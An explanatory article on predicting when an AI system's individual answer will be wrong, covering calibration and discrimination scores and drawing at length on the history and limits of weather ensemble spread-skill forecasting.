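# Forecasting whether an AI system will fail on a given query

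## What a forecast of failure is and how it is scored

A failure forecast is a probability that a particular answer from an AI system is wrong, given before anyone relies on that answer. Ordinary testing instead measures an average, the share of test questions that a system answers correctly. Machine learning researchers have built several kinds of predictor that try to go from this average to a forecast for a single answer. Meteorologists have worked for decades on a similar problem, predicting the days on which a weather forecast will be badly wrong.

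Chatbot answers about voting show why the average is not enough. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports how seven AI platforms answered questions before the American midterm elections. Researchers copied the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

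Suppose a voter asks for the last day to register in her county and gets a date back. That date is either right or wrong, while 13.9% is an average over all the answers, including hers. She can get a slightly more specific estimate by considering her platform, which matters a good deal: Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Place matters too, because voting rules differ by state and often by county and can change between elections, as de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) point out in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. But probably no one has graded enough answers about her county, on her platform, this month, to calculate an average for them. The average also depends on the grading standard. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete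 or outdated, a standard that counts omissions as well as errors.

A system that performs better on average can be less safe if its failures are harder to predict. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, imagine two driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night. The other does better overall but misses pedestrians at random. They consider the first safer because a human can drive at night, whereas nobody knows when to take over from the second.

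The subject model is the AI system whose failures someone wants to predict. Much of the literature uses the probability that an answer is right, called "confidence", and a failure forecast is one minus that number. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The success rate is the share of repeated attempts at one query that the model gets right.

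### Three moments at which to make the forecast

The earliest forecasts are made before the subject model receives the query. The forecaster then has the query's text and any records of how the subject model did on earlier queries. A separate model that learns from such records is called an assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues built their simplest assessors by turning each query's text into a list of numbers and fitting a standard classifier to past successes and failures. Forecasting this early can avoid running the subject model on queries it will get wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that a persuasive wrong answer cannot sway a predictor that never sees the answer.

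The next opportunity to forecast comes after the subject model has read the query but before it writes anything. Reading the query produces activations, which are long lists of numbers at each layer of the network, and a probe (a small classifier trained on those activations) can turn them into a probability. Alternatively, the user can ask the model for its chance of success before it starts to think. Researchers who use activations must take care to exclude any recorded after the answer begins. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, read the activations at the last piece of the prompt. An early version of their software kept recording after the model had begun to write, so readings meant to precede the answer included parts of it. They fixed the fault and added a test for it.

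The last moment to forecast is after the subject model has answered and before the user acts. The forecaster can then use the answer, any written reasoning, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and further answers to the same query if someone spends the compute to generate them. For example, a voter is at this point when she has the date on her screen but has not yet planned her week around it.

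Waiting changes the quantity under prediction, as well as the amount of evidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two quantities as

P(correct | question)

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on seven attempts out of ten. Before the model writes an answer, the best possible forecast is a 0.7 probability of success on every attempt. Afterwards, a forecaster that can tell right answers from wrong ones should give a probability near 1 to the seven correct answers and near 0 to the other three. Finlay and colleagues therefore train a model to give both estimates. They reward the early estimate for matching the success rate over repeated attempts, and the late one for matching the correctness of the single answer. A drop from the early estimate to the late one indicates that the attempt went worse than the model expected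 from the question.

### The weather forecaster's version

Weather centres usually run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that start from slightly different conditions or come from different models. The spread is how much these forecasts differ, usually measured by their standard deviation. A forecaster has more reason to trust a predicted high of 15 degrees if every forecast is within a degree of it than if they range from 9 to 21. Forecasters hope that the spread predicts the forecast error, which is the difference between the forecast (usually the ensemble mean) and the actual outcome.

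The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Spread skill correlation* warns that the correlation between spread and skill may be rather low even with a perfect model, because spread estimates the expected size of the error and not the error in an individual case. Failure forecasts for AI systems are similar, in that a forecast of 0.3 can be exactly right even if the answer turns out to be correct.

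### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

One outcome cannot prove a failure forecast of 0.3 right or wrong, so researchers score forecasters over many answers for calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the answers given a 0.3 chance of failure do fail. Discrimination is how well it gives failures higher risk scores than successes.

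Suppose a subject model answers 100 queries and gets 80 right. Forecaster A gives every answer a 0.80 probability of being right. Forecaster B gives 0.95 to 60 of the answers, of which 57 are right, and 0.575 to the other 40, of which 23 are right.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration. The scorer sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bin:

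ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average stated probability in bin|

Forecaster A has one bin, where 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80, so the gap is zero. Forecaster B has two bins, where 57 ÷ 60 = 0.95 and 23 ÷ 40 = 0.575, so both gaps are zero. Both forecasters therefore have a perfect ECE of zero.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Forecaster A ties every time and gets 0.5. For Forecaster B, the 80 right and 20 wrong answers form 80 × 20 = 1,600 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 pairs and the lower in 23 × 3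 = 69, and the remaining 562 are ties. Counting half the ties as wins gives (969 + 281) ÷ 1,600 = 0.78.

**The Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

- Forecaster A: (80 × 0.20² + 20 × 0.80²) ÷ 100 = 0.16
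- Forecaster B: (57 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² + 23 × 0.425² + 17 × 0.575²) ÷ 100 = 0.126

So calibration alone does not identify failures. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but does not help the user find the 20 wrong answers. Forecaster B puts 17 of them in a doubtful group of 40, so a user who checks only that group will find most of the failures. However, most answers in that group are right, and the other three failures are among the answers B marks as 95% safe.

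A forecaster can also have the opposite fault. Forecaster C, for example, sorts the queries exactly as B does but gives 0.99 to the good group and 0.90 to the doubtful one.

| Forecaster | Probability of a right answer | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.95 on 60, 0.575 on 40 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.126 |
| C | 0.99 on 60, 0.90 on 40 | 0.154 | 0.78 | 0.169 |

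C separates right answers from wrong ones as well as B does, yet it has a worse Brier score than A, which gives every answer the same forecast. A's fault is still the more serious one. Anyone with a record of past results can correct C by reading its 0.90 as 0.575, at least while new queries resemble the old ones, but relabelling A's single forecast would not separate the answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found C's pattern in several open models, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE.

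A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how one score can contain both qualities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, here squared, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is how far the success frequencies in the forecaster's groups lie from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the subject model, and here it is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Forecaster B has zero reliability error and a resolution of 0.60 × 0.15² + 0.40 × 0.225² = 0.034, so its score is 0.16 − 0.034 = 0.126. C has the same resolution, but its reliability error of 0.043 more than cancels it.

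### Forecaster A in practice

Real confidence signals can come close to Forecaster A. Ghosh and colleagues compared the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models state in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions that had both measures. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Anyone choosing between the two by ECE would have picked the one that is worse at finding errors. Stated confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed near the average. The models got only about 28% of these questions right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and test, stated confidence never rose above 0.50 after recalibration.

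Training can push a model in the same direction. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers minus the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model nearly always stated one of a few high confidence values, and training mostly changed how often it stated each one until its average confidence matched its accuracy. When the trained model moved from one mathematics test to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its mean confidence by 9.7%.

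ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. The probe that Ghosh and colleagues tested on those 842 questions scored 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on identical predictions. And because ECE is an average, it can mislead in the way the 13.9% did. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a model with an ECE of 0.045 over all its Portuguese requests but 0.312 on the requests about dates and times.

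Pacchiardi and colleagues note that Brier scores are hard to compare across subject models because the scale depends on how often the model fails. A forecaster that always predicts the model's average failure rate has no skill, but it scores 0.16 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem because a forecaster with no skill scores 0.5 whatever the failure rate.

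Researchers disagree about how much weight AUROC should carry. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers it less useful for deployment, because AUROC does not change when a model raises every confidence score equally, however overconfident the scores become. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because it ignores the scale of the scores, and both stated confidence and agreement among samples tend to be on the wrong scale. For finding failures alone, the second view seems stronger, because calibration is much easier to repair than AUROC. A user who needs the confidence score itself, say to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the effort of checking it, still needs calibration.

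AUROC can also measure how much waiting for the answer improves a forecast. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a model's activations and took its forecasts both before and after the model wrote its answer. AUROC rose from 0.785 to 0.884 in one domain and from 0.650 to 0.725 in another. Guessing scores 0.5, so the early forecasts already had between two thirds and three quarters of the late forecasts' advantage over guessing. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in the confidence that models state in words, with mostly modest gains from waiting and the largest in mathematics.

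## Does ensemble spread predict the weather forecast's error on a given day?

The quality of weather forecasts varies greatly from day to day. Meteorologists often measure it with the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from normal weather across a region. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters generally treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC* (Wobus and Kalnay, 1993) reports that the average score over a hemisphere for forecasts from the US National Meteorological Center (NMC) fell to 0.6 about six to eight days into the forecast. But many individual forecasts stayed above 0.9 for over a week, and many others dropped below zero in two or three days.

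Ensemble spread gives forecasters some warning of days when the forecast error will be large, but the warning is fairly weak for any single day. The correlation between spread and error is typically between 0.3 and 0.7. The relationship is much stronger for groups of days with similar spread.

### Why spread should track error

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and that estimate always contains small errors. The errors stay small in a stable flow, so the forecast remains good for days, but they grow quickly in an unstable flow and can soon put a storm in the wrong place.

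Forecasters do not know the errors in their starting estimate, but they can add artificial errors of about the same size, run the model from each altered start and see how fast the results separate. Wobus and Kalnay explain that this method assumes that, if the model is realistic enough, the instabilities that carry a forecast away from the real atmosphere also carry the ensemble members apart. *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Källén and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two temperature forecasts for London, made on 26 June in 1994 and in 1995. The members stayed close together for days in one year and spread apart in the other.

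Ensemble spread does not reliably predict error when all the members share a fault. If a model always moves storms too slowly, its members can forecast nearly the same wrong position for a storm, so the spread will be small even though the error is large.

Even with a good model, a large spread is weaker evidence about the forecast's error than a small one. Toth, Zhu and Marchok (2000), in *On the Ability of Ensembles to Distinguish Between Forecasts*, point out that a large spread comes from an unstable atmosphere combined with starting errors of the usual size. If the starting errors are smaller than usual that day, the forecast can still be accurate. Toth and colleagues therefore treat spread as a guide to the upper bound of the error rather than its expected value.

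Edward Epstein made the first attempt to predict forecast skill in this way in 1969. His equations would carry a probability distribution forward in time instead of a single state of the atmosphere. The method has to track how the error in each variable correlates with the errors in all the others, which takes too much computation for a realistic weather model. In 1974 Cecil Leith showed in simulations that a small number of forecasts from randomly altered starting states could provide some of the same information. Their average was a better forecast than a single run, and their differences gave an estimate of its error.

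Random alterations did not work well in a full weather model. Stefano Tibaldi, a contributor to Barkmeijer and colleagues' history, recalls that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tried them in 1979. The random errors were too unlike real weather patterns, and the smoothing built into the model removed them before they could grow. The idea then received little attention until about 1986, when Henk Tennekes told the centre's scientific advisers that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill". Tibaldi credits that remark with restarting the work. ECMWF produced its first operational ensemble in November 1992.

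By then both ECMWF and NMC had found better ways to alter the starting state. ECMWF used the small errors that it calculated would grow fastest over the first day or two. NMC used a method called breeding. It ran an altered forecast for six hours, shrank the difference from the unaltered forecast back to its original size, added that difference to the next starting state and repeated the cycle. After enough cycles, the difference consists mostly of the fastest-growing errors.

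### How strong the relationship is

In 1991 T. W. Barker published a test under very favourable conditions. He used the same model to produce the forecasts and the "real" atmosphere, so the forecasts had no model faults, and each ensemble had about 120 members. Wobus and Kalnay call the results "rather discouraging". The correlation between the spread and the error for the hemisphere was between 0.35 and 0.55 over the first ten days of the forecast, and lower after that. Squaring those correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the spread explained between 12% and 30% of the variation in error.

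This supports the American Meteorological Society's warning about perfect models. Wobus and Kalnay, crediting their colleague Huug van den Dool, explain that the atmosphere follows only one path, which may end up close to the forecast even on a day with a wide spread. For the same reason, the correlation between spread and error cannot exceed about 0.8, even for a perfect ensemble.

Barker's result is typical. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, list more than a dozen studies of subjects as different as tropical cyclone tracks and small-scale rainstorms. The relationship between spread and error was usually very scattered, and the correlations generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7.

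Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that spread predicts skill best when it is extreme, meaning very large or very small for the place in question. They also expect spread and skill to be more strongly correlated in places where spread changes a lot from day to day. If spread is nearly the same every day, it cannot distinguish days with accurate forecasts from days with poor ones, much as Forecaster A's probability of 0.80 for every answer could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

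Operational forecasts from two winters agreed with the second prediction, according to NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*. Two winters were too few to show why the spread varied, so the researchers ran a much simpler model over 21 years of observed weather. In three-day forecasts, the spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and the eastern Atlantic, where slow shifts in the large-scale circulation alter the jet streams. The advice about extremes is harder to apply because extreme values are rare and, as Whitaker and Loughe discuss, deciding what counts as extreme at a given location takes a large sample.

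Statistically correcting an ensemble can make its spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it can also remove some of the information that variation in the spread might have carried. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) reported this after examining temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River.

### Forecasts that are simply right or wrong

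Toth and colleagues ran a test closer to the AI problem, because each forecast was either right or wrong. The forecasts were of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), roughly five and a half kilometres up, which meteorologists use to map the large-scale flow. At each point on a grid over the Northern Hemisphere, they divided the possible heights into ten ranges that are equally likely in the long run. The forecast was the range with the most of the 14 ensemble members. They picked out the 10–15% of cases in which the most members agreed and the 10–15% in which the fewest did.

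| Forecast length | Success rate, most agreement | Success rate, ordinary single forecast, all cases | Success rate, least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 92% | 65% | 36% |
| 4 days | 71% | 34% | 17% |
| 12 days | 35% | 15% | 11% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A one-day forecast with little agreement was about as reliable as an average four-day forecast, or as a twelve-day forecast with unusually strong agreement. A user who knew only that one-day forecasts were right 65% of the time on average would be badly misled in both groups.

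These differences look much larger than a correlation of 0.5 would suggest, partly because averaging over many cases removes most of the luck in each one. The table also leaves out the middle 70–80% of cases, where the agreement is less informative. Toth and colleagues pooled all places and days, so some of the differences may come from places where the forecast is always easier.

When a forecast is marked right or wrong, the number of ensemble members that agree can predict its success better than their standard deviation does. Grimit and Mass tested this on 10,000 simulated forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble, again with ten equally likely ranges. They scored each predictor by how much it improved the Brier score over always stating the average success rate. The share of members in the most popular range improved the score by 10.3%, while the variance (the square of the standard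 deviation) improved it by only 2.5%. The variance predicted the size of the error better than the share did. Most of the AI answers in this field are marked right or wrong, so a count of agreeing answers is the closer equivalent of ensemble spread.

### The system that predicted skill every day

NMC began issuing daily predictions of its own forecasts' skill in 1990. It divided the globe into regions of 30 degrees of latitude by 60 degrees of longitude and predicted, for each region, the anomaly correlation of that day's 500 hPa forecast at six lead times, from half a day to five and a half days.

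NMC compared its main forecast, which started at midnight UTC, with four others. Three came from the British, Japanese and European centres, which had started them twelve hours earlier, and NMC had them by the time its own forecast was ready. The fourth was the average of NMC's own latest two forecasts. Wobus and Kalnay call this a "poor person's" ensemble because NMC did not run an ensemble for the purpose and the comparison took almost no extra computing.

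From these forecasts the system calculated three predictors:

- **Agreement** is the anomaly correlation between the NMC forecast and each of the other four, averaged.
- **Amplitude** is the typical size of the departures from normal in the NMC forecast, in units of 100 metres.
- **Persistence** is how closely the pattern in the forecast resembles the current one.

Every day the system fitted a new equation for each region and lead time, using the predictors from the previous 60 days and the scores those forecasts later received. It added a predictor only if that predictor contributed new information. The system then put the current day's values into the equation to get a predicted score. Over 95% of the equations included agreement, about 70% included amplitude and about 45% included persistence.

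The 60-day window was a compromise. In earlier tests, 60 days worked better than 30, and 90 days brought no improvement. With windows of 30 to 45 days, the system made large errors more often when the weather changed from one regime to another, particularly in the tropics. But using only recent forecasts let the system adapt quickly when one of the centres changed its model.

For North America at 3.5 days, the equations for the spring of 1993 average out to:

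predicted anomaly correlation = 0.66 × agreement + 0.12 × amplitude + 0.06 × persistence + 0.08

The average inputs that season were 0.83, 0.98 and 0.29, which give:

0.66 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.29 + 0.08 = 0.76

Suppose the other centres disagree more than usual one day, and agreement falls from 0.83 to 0.63. The predicted score drops to 0.63, close to the limit of usefulness. An equal fall in persistence would lower it by only about 0.01. (The real system used a different equation each day, so these figures show the weight of each input and are not predictions it issued.)

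Wobus and Kalnay's best example comes from 8 March 1993, five days before the great blizzard hit the east coast of North America. The system correctly predicted that the five-and-a-half-day forecast would be good over North America and poor over Japan. The errors were about the same size in both regions, but the flow over North America was so far from normal that the forecast still captured its general direction. Over Japan the departure from normal was small, so an error of the same size made the predicted pattern wrong. Wobus and Kalnay say that this case was exceptionally good.

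The results for the whole season were more mixed. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for March to May 1993.

| Region | 3.5-day forecast | 5.5-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Japan | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Europe | 0.48 | 0.34 |

After looking at many such series, Wobus and Kalnay judged that a correlation above 0.4 is useful for following slow changes in skill, such as a run of good or bad weeks, and that about 0.6 is needed for following changes from one day to the next. These thresholds are subjective, but they are one of the few attempts to say how useful a given correlation is to a forecaster. By the 0.6 standard, the system could pick out individual bad days over North America at 3.5 days but not at 5.5. Over Europe it could not do so at either lead time, though Wobus and Kalnay thought that even the 5.5-day predictions followed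 the slower changes.

Wobus and Kalnay think the correlation was low in Europe because forecasts there were more consistently good, which left less variation to predict. North Africa had worse and more variable forecasts, and its correlations ranged from 0.6 to 0.73. This resembles Whitaker and Loughe's finding about variation in spread, and it means that a correlation from one region is a poor guide to how well the same method will work in another.

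Averaged over a year, the correlation in the northern mid-latitudes fell from 0.65 for forecasts 1.5 days ahead to 0.45 for forecasts 5.5 days ahead. Correlations were about 10 to 15% higher on the 60 days used to fit the equations than on new forecasts. *3 Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC* (Wobus and Kalnay, 1995) added another year of results, and agreement was still by far the most important predictor.

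### Why four comparison forecasts did better than 120 members

NMC's correlations were higher than Barker's, even though Barker had a perfect model and about thirty times as many forecasts. Wobus and Kalnay attribute this mainly to the realism of their small ensemble. Each centre made its own estimate of the current atmosphere and had spent years developing its own model, so the differences between centres reflected real uncertainty about both. Barker's random starting errors took time to develop into growing weather patterns, and his correlation was zero at the start of the forecast.

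A later experiment suggests that better starting errors cannot be the whole explanation. Houtekamer and Derome also used a perfect model, but they bred their starting errors as NMC did. Wobus and Kalnay report that Houtekamer and Derome's correlations were between 0.4 and 0.47 throughout the first ten days. The correlations no longer started low, but they stayed well below NMC's best. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Houtekamer and Derome's model was simple and had fewer kinds of instability than the real atmosphere.

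Using several models probably helped too. In the tropics, forecast errors came mostly from faults in the models, and the centres' forecasts disagreed mostly because their models differed. An ensemble made with one model cannot represent that kind of uncertainty. Wobus and Kalnay also found that these centres' forecasts no longer resembled each other much more than they resembled the real weather, which had been an old complaint about forecasts. Outside the tropics, NMC's forecast agreed only slightly better with the other centres' forecasts than with the atmosphere, and in the tropics it agreed better with the atmosphere.

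However, Barker predicted the size of the error, whereas NMC predicted the anomaly correlation. The anomaly correlation is probably easier to predict because it depends partly on the amplitude of the forecast pattern, which forecasters know in advance. In the March 1993 example, a prediction of error size would have rated the forecasts for North America and Japan about equally poor. Wobus and Kalnay argue that their advantage is still not a statistical artefact, because the North American forecast did capture the flow better. They also note that the skill of the operational models may have varied more than that of Barker's simpler model, which would have left more variation to predict.

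The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered. NMC's results show that a few independently built forecasts can give a useful warning, but not that four of them would beat 120 forecasts from one model at predicting the same score.

### Cheaper predictors

An ensemble takes a lot of computation because every member needs its own run of the weather model. In *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, Roulston (2005) tested whether predictors that need only a single forecast could replace ensemble spread, using ECMWF's ensemble forecasts for North America in 2004. One predictor was the average error at the same location over the latest 30 forecasts that could be checked. The other was the local gradient, which is how steeply the forecast quantity changes across the map. The gradient should matter because a forecast that puts a weather system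 slightly out of place will be most wrong where conditions change sharply.

Of the three predictors, spread had the strongest correlation with the size of the error in four-day forecasts of 500 hPa height, at 0.43, compared with 0.27 for past errors and 0.25 for the gradient. Roulston also sorted the same forecasts by spread and averaged the errors in blocks of 1,000. The average error rose almost linearly with spread. Spread therefore predicted the average error of 1,000 forecasts well, even though it predicted individual errors poorly.

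At first sight, past errors predicted the error in forecasts of temperature near the ground nearly as well as spread did. The table shows the percentage of the variation in error that each predictor explained in four-day temperature forecasts.

| Predictor | All locations pooled | Each location separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 14.7% | 10.8% |
| Recent errors at that location | 13.1% | 6.2% |
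| Local gradient | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| All three combined | 20.7% | 15.5% |

A predictor can improve its pooled figure by identifying places that are always harder to forecast than others. A forecaster in one town already knows how hard her own town is, and wants to know whether today's forecast is worse than usual. In the second column, which is the relevant one for her, past errors lose more than half of their predictive value, and spread also loses some. Tests of AI failure forecasts can have the same problem, since a predictor that has learned only that mathematics questions are harder than geography questions will score well on a mixture of the two.

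All three predictors together explained more than spread alone in both columns, so the two that are easy to compute added information that the ensemble lacked. For 500 hPa height the gain was small, from 18.4% to 19.1% in the pooled data.

Forecasters can also predict error by comparing today's forecast for Friday with yesterday's. Finocchio and Hogan, in *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems to Estimate Medium Range Temperature Forecast Error*, tested this at 27 weather stations in the northeastern United States from February to May 2007. Consistency between successive forecasts was the best predictor of error for roughly the first five days, and spread was better beyond nine days. Spread often explained more than 60% of the variation, but only after they had averaged the errors of forecasts with similar spread, so these percentages are comparable with Roulston's figures for blocks of 1,000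 and not with those in the table.

### Learning to predict the uncertainty

Scher and Messori (2018), in *Predicting weather forecast uncertainty with machine learning*, tried to estimate predictability without an ensemble. They trained a neural network on past forecasts to take the state of the atmosphere at the start of a forecast and output a single number for how predictable the weather is compared with what is usual at that time of year. An assessor serves the same purpose for an AI system.

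Scher and Messori found that the network was less skilful than an ensemble but better than a range of other methods that do not run a weather model. It also takes very little compute to run once trained. The main limit on its performance seemed to be the number of past forecasts available for training. That problem may be getting worse as weather models improve, because there are fewer recent failures to learn from. Mockert (2022), in *Predicting the forecast skill for the European region*, cites a count of "forecast busts", in which ECMWF's six-day forecast for Europe fails badly. The count fell from 70 in 1990 to about five a year by 2011.

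Mockert used neural networks to predict the skill of ECMWF's forecasts for Europe over three winters from the ensemble spread and the state of the atmosphere. At lead times of 4 to 11 days, the networks did significantly better than a prediction based on the long-term average. They also matched or beat a prediction based on spread alone. Their most confident predictions were more skilful than the rest, which fits Whitaker and Loughe's advice to pay most attention to extreme cases.

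Ensemble spread was the most important input for all three of Mockert's network designs at every lead time up to 15 days. One network relied on it so heavily that misleading spread sometimes caused a wrong prediction. So learning from past results seems to add to the information in spread, but has not replaced it.

Grönquist and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Weather Uncertainty with Deep Convnets*, trained a neural network to estimate the spread of a full ensemble from a small set of simulations. This saves computing time, but because the network is trained to reproduce the spread and not the error, its estimates should have the same limits as the spread itself for predicting error.

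### When the weather model is a neural network

AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of skill, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. However, Lerch (2026) points out in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather prediction* that most of the work on these models has produced single forecasts with no estimate of uncertainty. Running an AI model takes so little computing that making a large ensemble with one should be easy.

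Altering the starting state may not have the right effect in an AI weather model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, and that very different designs seem to share this deficiency. The case for using spread to predict error depends on artificial errors growing as real ones do. If small errors fail to grow in an AI model, its ensemble members could stay close together on a day when the real atmosphere is highly unstable, much as the random errors died away in ECMWF's 1979 trial.

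A neural network can produce an ensemble without altering the initial conditions. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) tested two such methods, retraining the network several times and dropping some of its weights at random. Both represent uncertainty about the model rather than about the current weather.

Some recent evidence suggests that separately trained models sometimes fail on different days. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) counted forecast busts over Europe, North America and East Asia from June 2024 to February 2026. It compared ECMWF's physics-based model, an AI model, and a hybrid that steers the physics-based model towards the forecasts of a second AI model. The hybrid had far fewer busts than the physics-based model and about as many as the AI model, but its busts did not always fall on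 the same dates as the AI model's. When only one of these two fails badly, their forecasts must differ, so a forecaster who compared them would have some warning, as NMC's forecasters had from the other centres. When both fail, their forecasts may agree, and the forecaster would then have no warning.

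## How well a perfect forecast of failure could do

In weather forecasting, the correlation between ensemble spread and forecast error cannot reach 1, because part of every error is luck. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore better judged against the score of a forecaster who knows exactly how uncertain each day's forecast is. That score depends on how much the uncertainty varies from day to day. For an AI system, it depends on how much the chance of a right answer varies from query to query.

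### Each error is a single draw

A forecast's spread describes how widely its error could vary, but we see only one error each day. Suppose Monday's forecast has twice the spread of Tuesday's, and both spreads are exactly right. If the errors follow a bell curve, Tuesday's forecast will have the larger error about 30% of the time.

A single error is not enough to infer the shape of the distribution it came from, so Grimit and Mass recommend grouping days with similar spread and treating their errors as draws from one distribution. In a good ensemble, the variance of the errors in each group should closely match the ensemble variance. This is why Roulston's averages over blocks of 1,000 forecasts rose steadily with spread, even though the individual errors were only loosely related to it.

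### The limit for weather forecasts

In 1993 the meteorologist P. L. Houtekamer published a simple model of how strong the correlation can be. The spread σ changes from day to day, and its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation β. On a day with spread σ, the error is σ × w, where w is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ensemble is perfect, so the forecaster knows σ exactly but cannot predict w.

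The units do not affect a correlation, so the typical (median) spread can be 1. The standard formulas for this kind of distribution then give:

mean of σ = e^(β²/2)

mean of σ² = e^(2β²)

variance of σ = e^(2β²) − e^(β²)

Ignoring its sign, w has an average size of √(2/π), or about 0.80. A day with spread σ therefore has an average error of 0.80σ, and it follows that:

covariance of σ and the size of the error = √(2/π) × variance of σ

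variance of the size of the error = e^(2β²) − (2/π)e^(β²)

The squared correlation ρ² is the square of the covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(2β²) leaves:

ρ² = (2/π)(1 − e^(−β²)) ÷ (1 − (2/π)e^(−β²))

| β | Range of spread on about two thirds of days (typical spread = 1) | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.13 |
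| 0.3 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 to 2.46 | 0.70 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.80 |

Grimit and Mass put β between 0.3 and 0.5 for real ensembles, so even a perfect ensemble would usually have a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53. Barker's "discouraging" correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 were therefore about as high as this model allows. In NOAA's simulation of 21 winters, the regions with the most variable spread had a β above 0.28, the value at which the limit is 0.34. Pooling forecasts from many places usually raises β, because some places always have more spread than others. This may partly explain why Roulston's figures were higher for pooled forecasts than for separate locations.

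The limit also depends on the choice of score. According to Hopson, Weiss and Webster's *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error cannot exceed √(1/3), or 0.58, while the limit for standard deviation and absolute error is 0.80. They measure the variation in spread with a ratio, g, which is the square of the average spread divided by the average of the squared spread. In Houtekamer's model, g equals e^(−β²). When g is close to 1, the spread hardly changes, and a fixed estimate based on past errors may be able to replace the ensemble with much less computation.

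### The limit for right-or-wrong answers

A similar limit for answers marked right or wrong takes only elementary probability. Let p be a query's true success rate and p̄ the average of p over all queries. The ideal forecaster knows p for every query but has not seen the answer. The outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is p plus some luck, and the luck averages zero at every value of p. So:

covariance of p and the outcome = Var(p)

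variance of the outcome = p̄(1 − p̄)

squared correlation = Var(p) ÷ (p̄(1 − p̄))

The last quantity is also the fraction by which the ideal forecaster lowers the Brier score, compared with always forecasting the average success rate. In Murphy's decomposition, it is resolution divided by uncertainty.

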